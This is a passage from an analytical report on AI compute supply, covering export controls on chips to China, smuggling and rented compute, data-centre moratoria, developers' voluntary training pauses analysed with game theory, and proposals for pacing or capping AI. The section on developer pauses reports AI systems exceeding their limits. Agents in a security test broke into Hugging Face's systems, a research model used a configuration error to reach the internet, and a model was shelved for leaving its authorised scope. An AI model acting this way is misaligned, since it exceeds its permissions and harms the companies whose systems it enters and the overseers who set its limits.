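According to Epoch AI's report, interest in diverted chips appeared to drop when the United States allowed the H20 again in July 2025. If so, many buyers had turned to smugglers only because legal chips were unavailable. That would be consistent with their demand for compute staying the same while its source changed.

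#### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the controls began, partly because data centres there served customers in China. The article describes this as demand plummeting in China and rising next door, but in this report's terms, purchases moved while the users stayed in China.

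The US government tried to stop this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the restrictions (BIS, 2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use the controlled chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre had already installed.

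The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales inside China were running at less than $10 billion a year before they stopped. The forecast doesn't measure Chinese demand alone, because the rule also requires licences for many chip exports to five other countries. But as a rough guide, it suggests that the computing power Chinese companies wanted abroad was worth several times what they could legally import.

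Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If that is right, the rule will change who uses the chips but have almost no effect on how many are in use. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, by contrast, are out of circulation for everyone as long as nobody installs them.

#### Domestic chips

Controls on American chips also increased orders for Chinese ones, especially Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's reported 2025 target at 400,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend chips and no Nvidia hardware. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites Chinese press reports that the Chinese government plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $300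 billion) on computing infrastructure and wants 80 per cent of it to come from domestic suppliers.

Some chips that count as domestic were made abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei's sales figures therefore overstate how much of the missing supply Chinese factories have replaced.

#### What Chinese developers say

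Developers in China have complained about the shortage for years. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When the United States restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the move "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Companies may exaggerate the problem to excuse their own delays or to get the controls relaxed, but these companies' spending is consistent with their statements.

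### How far the controls reduced use

Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

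Export controls may not explain China's low share of AI computing power, because American companies also have more to spend. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But their revenue may be low partly because they lacked the computing power to sell more.

The share of the withheld supply that smuggling replaced depends on how much China would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. The table shows how much of the gap diverted chips filled under different assumptions about the share of the world's total that China might have had without the controls.

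| China's share without controls | Compute it would have had | Gap left by legal and domestic supply | Part of the gap filled by diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 million | 2.1 million | 31% |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 5.4 million | 12% |

Total leakage was higher than the last column shows, because the controls prompted some domestic production and Chinese companies rented compute abroad. Even so, smuggling left most of the gap open in all three cases. But if China would have had only 10 per cent of the world's compute without the controls, smuggled chips filled about two thirds of the gap, and the controls achieved much less than their supporters believe.

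#### Rationed services and forgone research

A shortage of compute has limited what Chinese developers can do. In February 2025, after its R1 model suddenly became popular, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research. American developers have also run short, and Anthropic limited its subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it lacked capacity. The controls probably made the Chinese shortage worse, but developers would have had to ration some use without them.

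Lin's remark also suggests that a chip shortage reduces experiments first, because companies usually give paying customers priority. The shortage may therefore slow the next model while today's users notice little. Usage statistics would then understate the effect of the controls.

#### The lag of Chinese models

If the controls slow research, Chinese models should fall behind. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to eight months. These estimates measure different gaps, but they overlap a good deal because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

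GLM-5.2's results show how much the gap varies by task. Tom's Hardware reports that in June 2026 it narrowly beat Fable 5 in a coding ranking based on human preference. On a test of long office projects, it scored 1,266 points, behind Claude Opus 4.8 with 1,356 and Fable with 1,587. Long projects are among the tasks businesses pay most for.

The lag is a poor measure of the controls' effect, though. Chinese developers can narrow it by learning from published research and the output of American models, neither of which requires many chips, and by using diverted or rented chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. If the study is right, these models may show only that Chinese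 developers can still use restricted chips, not that withholding chips has no effect.

The number of chips matters more for running models than for matching a benchmark score. A developer can train one very good model on a modest cluster and still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people. Withholding chips could therefore greatly reduce use of a developer's models even if their benchmark scores lag by only a few months.

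### The dispute over long-run effects

Critics of the controls argue that they created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Without Nvidia's best chips, companies such as Alibaba have to buy from Huawei and help it fix faults in its products, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument when he lobbied for H200 sales to China. Some critics add that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to train and run models more efficiently, so the country now needs fewer chips for the same work.

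Supporters reply that China planned to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and adopted self-sufficiency targets in 2015. They also point out that domestic supply remains small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI found earlier that Chinese supply was also spread across many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder. The Council on Foreign Relations, as cited by Tom's Hardware, projects that by 2027 the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best.

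The ETO collection includes a claim that Chinese firms captured 41 per cent of global AI chip shipments in 2025, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's estimate. The figure probably describes the Chinese market and counts chips regardless of their computing power. If so, the two are compatible, and the figure also shows how far Chinese firms have replaced Nvidia in China.

Huawei's output can grow even as its share of the world's compute falls. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If Nvidia grows at that rate for two years, its output will be 6.25 times as large. Huawei's share can then drop from 4 to 1 per cent while its own output rises by more than half. Critics who point to Huawei's growth and supporters who point to its small share may therefore both be right.

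The Chinese government's treatment of the H200 weakens the critics' case somewhat. If US controls were what protected Huawei, allowing American chips back should have exposed it to competition. The Chinese government prevented that by withholding import approval, and it might have done the same in 2022 if American chips had remained available. But being cut off may be why it no longer wants to depend on them.

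Three kinds of data would help settle the dispute. Comparing China's output of AI chips with the targets companies and officials set before October 2022 would show whether production grew faster than planned. Orders for Huawei's chips during a period when companies could freely buy H200s would show how much of its market depends on protection. Comparing the compute that Chinese and American developers need for models of equal quality, before and after 2022, would show whether scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. The Chinese trend alone would not be enough, because American engineers have also been getting more efficient.

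### Data centres that moved and data centres that nobody built

Chips need buildings and electricity, and some governments have limited those instead. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of its land and power. It lifted the pause in January 2022, but in July 2023 it awarded only about 80 megawatts of new capacity, on top of the roughly 1,400 megawatts the country already had.

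Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted roughly 1,600, including planned sites and those under construction. Growth displaced from Singapore, the usual explanation, can account for only part of this increase. If Singapore's 1,400 megawatts had grown by 10 per cent a year, it would have added about 460 in three years. Even if all of that had gone to Johor, most of its sites would have needed other customers. Cheap land, the worldwide AI boom and Chinese companies' need for chips abroad also brought it business.

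Some capacity probably didn't move. Companies can train a model almost anywhere, but a bank may want its systems close to its traders or within its own country's jurisdiction. By 2024 less than 2 per cent of Singapore's data-centre space was vacant, and rents were among the highest in the world. Customers who could easily have moved to Johor would be unlikely to have paid those rents, which suggests that demand for space in Singapore itself survived the pause and that part of it went unmet.

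From late 2021 the grid operator in practice refused new connections for data centres in the Dublin area, and it expected to continue until about 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, because companies with existing connections kept adding servers. A ban on new connections leaves already approved capacity in place, and operators can have a lot of it unused when the ban begins.

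Projects that Dublin turned away could go elsewhere, including to other European cities with spare power. It is hard to tell how many projects developers moved and how many they dropped, because companies usually consider several sites for a data centre and announce only the one they choose. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy that lets data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage of their own. Developers can now connect at an extra cost instead of being refused, and those with valuable uses for the capacity will pay it.

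A pause on data-centre approvals in Texas in August 2026 is too recent for a similar comparison. Even the fastest builders need about four months for a large site, so a data centre held up in August would probably not have been running by November even without the pause. Finding out whether capacity moved would require tracking individual projects to see whether the same companies soon applied for similar amounts of power in other states.

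Moving capacity abroad can also expose it to new restrictions. The US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, with an exception for American companies, so some of Johor's data centres may now lack the chips they were designed for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under the same requirement. Data centres in those countries were among the alternatives for Chinese customers.

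### Leakage over months and over years

In the first months after a restriction, buyers mostly use what they already have. Chinese companies still had the chips they had bought before October 2022, and Dublin's data centre operators still had unused grid connections. CNAS's guess for 2023 implies that smuggling replaced almost none of the lost supply in the first year. Anyone judging the controls at that point would have found very little leakage, but also only a small effect on use.

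Leakage grew over the following years, as theory predicts when other suppliers have time to expand. Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted compute rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The US government also contributed to the increase by tightening the rules while buyers were finding alternatives. Its restriction on the H20 in April 2025 made smuggling more profitable, and its rule on remote access may do so again.

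Because the AI market is growing quickly, a replacement source of compute must also grow quickly to keep offsetting the same share of withheld chips. Diverted compute roughly tripled in a year, slightly faster than new capacity grew worldwide. Shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 totalled 2 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. If smugglers deliver the same number of chips each year, or Huawei's output grows by only a quarter, they will replace a shrinking share of what China would otherwise have bought. Leakage can therefore fall even while alternative suppliers expand. The simple formula does not account for this because it assumes a market of fixed size.

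Four years of scarcity have not visibly reduced Chinese companies' demand for computing power. They have paid double for diverted chips, rented others abroad and ordered millions of less powerful ones. Their demand for American chips in particular may be easier to reduce. If the Chinese government keeps directing them to domestic processors, and they rewrite their software to run on those, they may buy fewer Nvidia chips even when both governments allow the sales.

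## Why demand stays high, and what developers' own restraint changes

Chinese companies kept buying chips through four years of export controls because they expected to profit from them and feared falling behind without them. AI users, developers and governments elsewhere have similar reasons to want more, and removing supply leaves most of those reasons in place. A developer's own pause is different because the company holding back supply is also one of the largest buyers of compute, and it may need fewer chips while it pauses. Its rivals may also want fewer, or they may want more in order to get ahead.

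### Reasons to want more AI

Firms buy AI mainly because their staff get more done with it, but much of the gain is lost before it reaches profits. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. A team that does 2.8 times as much coding and publishes 1.3 times as many releases does more than twice as much coding per release as before.

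McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar gap between use and profit. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Firms may keep buying AI because they expect profits later, once they have reorganised their work. If so, demand is fragile, since disappointed firms could cut their spending even if no government removed any compute or models. Or each firm may buy AI to keep up with its competitors, in which case customers get most of the benefit through lower prices and better products. This demand can last for years without raising anyone's profits, because a firm that stops buying while its competitors continue falls behind.

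Investors are already nervous about which companies AI will hurt. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up this work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during that day's trading. A software company whose customers might start writing their own programs has a strong reason to use AI itself, if only to cut costs.

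Developers want compute because it brings in revenue, which their investors expect to grow fast. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, more than any company before it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

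Developers are also heavy users of their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems. A better model therefore helps its developer build the next one faster, which makes compute worth more to the developer than customers currently pay for it. In the extreme case, models would build their own successors without human involvement, which researchers call full *recursive self-improvement*. Amodei thinks current AI can't do this but may be able to soon.

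Governments want AI for defence, including defence against cyberattacks, and they fear depending on somebody else's. China's refusal to let in most H200 chips and the reactions to the loss of Fable 5 both reflect that fear. Even people who want slower progress share it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing down but also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants the United States to keep its export controls. Withholding AI from a government is therefore more likely to make it seek its own supply than lose interest.

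### Two models of a race

Whether one developer's restraint makes its rivals want less compute depends on what those rivals gain by going ahead alone. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple games that model this. In both, two developers each decide whether to proceed with a more powerful AI model or hold back. The scores in the table are invented, and a higher score is better for the developer.

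| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one proceeds | 4 for that one, 1 for the other | 3 for that one, 1 for the other |
| Both proceed | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by proceeding, whatever its rival does. A developer that proceeds scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival proceeds. So both proceed and score 2, though each would score 3 if both held back. When one developer stops, the other still gains a point by proceeding, so it wants as much training compute as before. It may want more compute overall, because it can win customers from the developer that stopped and will need chips to serve them.

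In the *assurance game*, going ahead alone is worth less to a developer than a shared slowdown, perhaps because it fears what its own model might do. If its rival holds back, the developer scores 4 for holding back and 3 for proceeding. If its rival proceeds, it scores 1 for holding back and 2 for proceeding. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does. A developer that sees its rival stop, and believes the rival will not secretly continue, no longer wants compute for its next big training run. In this game, one developer's restraint lowers the other's demand, because the other would buy less compute at the same price.

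If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and proceeding scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half, so a developer needs to trust that its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

More rivals make a slowdown harder to achieve. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, and the slowdown fails if any one of them proceeds. The chance that all four hold back is about 41 per cent. The developer will then proceed, even though it would prefer a slowdown and thinks each rival will probably join one.

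Neither game includes customers. If all developers stop, they may want less compute for training, but the people who would have bought the new models will still want them.

Company leaders' public statements fit the assurance game. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was open to slowing down, since it gains if they stop. Developers' policies and actions are therefore better evidence than their statements.

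For example, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with either game, because in both a developer scores lowest when it holds back while a rival proceeds. But a developer with a long lead can stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumes.

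### What happened when developers held back

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a major training run without a long lead. OpenAI had already paused training twice. The table lists the main episodes since the summer of 2026. *Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Reinforcement learning* comes later, when the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successful attempts.

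| Episode | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and training in riskier environments | Other training | Several weeks |
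| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales of existing models and security tests | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No published end date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

Most of these pauses followed an event that alarmed the developer. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its own safety rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The September pause began after a research model used a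 configuration error to get limited internet access.

Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic's delay in November is the exception, since Amodei says it was a precaution and no incident prompted it.

#### Where the compute went

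OpenAI put much of the compute it had reserved for training to other uses. CPO Magazine reports that in August the company gave the scheduled time to smaller training runs and tests of its safeguards. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes these tests as using a lot of compute. The tests uncovered previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, once OpenAI had fixed them.

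The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. An experiment in which a model's activity used 100 units of compute now needs about 120. So although OpenAI's restraint slowed its research for a few weeks, it probably increased the compute needed for a given amount of research.

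Freed chips could in principle have gone to customers or other companies, which would have eased the 2026 shortage. But a developer that expects to resume within weeks has little reason to give up chips it has rented for years. Although Anthropic's delay is longer, the company is continuing smaller research projects. These pauses are therefore closer to changing how compute is used than to removing it.

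#### Whether rivals slowed

Rivals did not visibly follow OpenAI's slowdown in August. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up. *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic said it would not pause and cited a 186-page safety report. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

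Developers also kept releasing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak, partisan source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its training run. These launches are weak evidence about whether anyone slowed in response, because developers train a model months before they release it. A slowdown in September would show up as fewer or later releases in 2027.

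By December OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back at least twice, but each gave its own reasons and neither knew much about what the other was doing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply similar standards. So the pauses don't show whether a developer will stop when it can see that its rivals have.

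#### Whether customers moved

Customers had little reason to leave, because most of the pauses affected models that nobody could buy yet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued in August. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month pretraining of the next model should have begun. It has since paused the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but its existing models remain on sale.

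Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a planned product from buyers. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost an improvement they had never tried. Some may have chosen a competitor's model instead, but how many can't be worked out from a company's total sales, because too much else changed that autumn.

Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, buyers who wanted the most capable model had more time to find one elsewhere.

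#### How much the restraint cost

OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says a six-week delay is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from appearing to have made a sacrifice, so outside estimates are useful.

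Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses its model of AI progress. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run will start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, but even if the true figure were a week, Anthropic would make up the other five. The estimate covers only technical progress, and a company that launches six weeks late can lose customers even if its technology later catches up.

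Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do the company little financial harm. Investors may also have known about the delay already, because a delay of more than a month was mentioned in the prospectus of 26 October.

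Tech Trenches raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals deciding whether to slow down can't check the pause either, so in the assurance game it does little to raise *p*.

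The developers' pauses are hard to explain with the scores in the table, since both games give the lowest score to a developer that holds back alone. The pauses may have been too short and partial to count as holding back. Or proceeding may have become more dangerous for the developer itself, whose agents had attacked other companies' systems or might do so. Amodei adds that careful companies attract better staff and that rivals then copy their practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic tries to lead on capabilities to have this influence, and so encourages others to race on capabilities too.

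### Proposals to slow down together

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). *Pacing* means choosing how fast capabilities advance. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts it with a complete pause, which he thinks might leave a country in a worse position than when the pause began. He also warns that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

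Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would then manage the pace together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. They could eventually help with the problem Tech Trenches identifies by confirming that a training run had stopped.

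In his November essay, he calls for legislation. The most specific measure he proposes is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, with an exemption for safety and security research. A waiting period restricts the developer's own use of the model for research but doesn't stop customers from buying it. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, though both estimates are very uncertain.

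OpenAI prefers common limits on capability. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would start. Reaching agreement may be slow. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expresses doubt that the company has grasped how hard it will be to bring in every frontier developer.

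#### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that developers spend on making models more capable. Each company would log what its chips do, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. It would then shift compute to safety research and customers. The table gives part of their hypothetical example.

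| Use of a developer's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on more capable models | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |

Customers would get about 2.7 times as much compute as before. The proposal would delay better models but make existing ones more plentiful, and probably cheaper. People would use more AI, build more of their work around it and perhaps want still more in future. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

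The plan depends on honest logs. In the full version, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

#### A worldwide cap on compute

Some researchers want a cap that binds every country. Apart from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the most detailed plan is the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It combines limits built into the chips, a worldwide register of who has them, and legal controls on exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues claim only that the tools for a pause could exist, not that governments are ready to adopt the plan.

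*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that others comply with agreements on AI development. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if countries let them in, but most other methods need years of research. A developer could split a forbidden training run among many small sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with only a few thousand chips.

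One promising method would slow the connections between groups of chips. Suppose 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything outside. They can still answer users' requests, since text contains little data, but they can't exchange the huge volumes of data with other groups that a large training run requires.

#### Why a worldwide cap leaves demand unmet

A cap that binds every supplier prevents leakage because no supplier can replace what it removes. Suppose a government removes 10 of 100 units of compute, and the elasticity of demand is 0.3. If other producers have some room to expand, as in the earlier example, use falls by 2.3 units and the price rises by 8 per cent. If no producer may expand, the elasticity of supply is zero, so use falls by the full 10 units and the price rises by roughly a third.

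Demand is the same in both cases. If sellers rationed compute instead of raising prices, the missing 10 units would be unmet demand for as long as the cap lasted. A cap on training would also leave demand unmet while it lasted, but the demand would be for a better model that nobody has built, so there is no price we can use to measure it.

A worldwide cap also makes cheating more profitable, because the shortage that makes the cap effective raises what a hidden chip can earn. In the example, the chip would earn a third more than before. This is why so much of these proposals is about inspection. If the cap changed the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, developers and governments would have less reason to cheat, but ordinary buyers would want just as much AI as before.

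Suppliers elsewhere might offset less of a slowdown in one country than the formula implies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The formula assumes that other suppliers can expand on their own, but those that depend partly on the developer that stops replace less of what it withholds.

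How long this would hold is uncertain. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will require slowing down for many years. Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China, and wants the United States to pause first to gain time and show that it is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

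### Whether a pause would end in a jump

Opponents of a pause argue that factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better ways to train models while it lasted. When the pause ended, developers could use both at once and leap to much more powerful models. People would have no chance to learn from the intermediate ones, so the pause might make AI more dangerous. Researchers call this accumulated potential an *overhang*.

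The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose the pause forbids training runs larger than today's for two years. Suppose also that world AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a factor of about 2.5 a year, and that better algorithms double what developers can achieve with each chip every year. Compute would grow by a factor of 6.25 and algorithms would add a factor of 4, so the first big run after the pause could be 25 times as powerful as the last one before it. The table compares this with slower growth.

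| During a two-year pause | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue at full speed | 6.25 times | 4 times | 25 times |
| Algorithms improve at half speed | 6.25 times | 2 times | 12.5 times |
| Algorithms improve at half speed and the number of chips stays constant | None | 2 times | 2 times |

Demand largely determines which row applies. If a pause covers only training, customers still pay to use existing models, so cloud companies keep buying chips to run them. Those chips could switch to training the day the pause ended and drive the jump. The last row applies only if governments also limit chip production, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, or if customers want less.

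A strict pause would probably slow algorithmic progress if it limited experiments as well as large runs, as Larsen and Dean propose, because researchers need compute to test new methods. A limit on large runs alone might not slow it. As a small example, Lifland estimates that a six-week delay will set Anthropic back only a few days, because better methods will make up for nearly all of the lost time. But this estimate comes from a model, and the run has not started yet.

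Supporters of a pause also reply that the jump would only bring AI to the level it would have reached anyway. In the first row of the table, developers without a pause would have made two fivefold steps and reached the same 25. With the pause, the world would have had two extra years to prepare, and the models in use during those years would have been less dangerous. This reply works against the claim that a pause makes AI more powerful in the end, but not against the worry about a sudden change, because safety researchers learn a lot from testing each generation before the next one exists.

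How a pause ends may therefore matter more than how long it lasts. Governments could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, as Finke recommends for a treaty, and let developers study the models at each step before allowing the next. They would also have to lower the limit, or raise it more slowly, as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit by checking how little compute developers need to match earlier models.

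Stepwise limits would be hard to keep if the pressure to proceed had been building for years. Companies would own the chips, customers would be waiting for better models, and any government that suspected another of cheating would want to lift the limits at once.

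## What happened when other goods were taken off the market

Governments and companies have so far withheld AI only in some places or for short periods. They have kept other goods off the market for longer, and researchers have measured how buyers and suppliers responded. In most of these cases, someone could still supply the good or something similar. The main exception is the phase-out of ozone-depleting gases.

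### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest physical parallel to AI, because the good China removed in 2021 was computing power. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and miners run specialised computers that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes one miner wins, adds a batch of transactions to the currency's records and collects a reward in bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the *hash rate*, the number of guesses all miners make per second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), which is a billion billion guesses per second.

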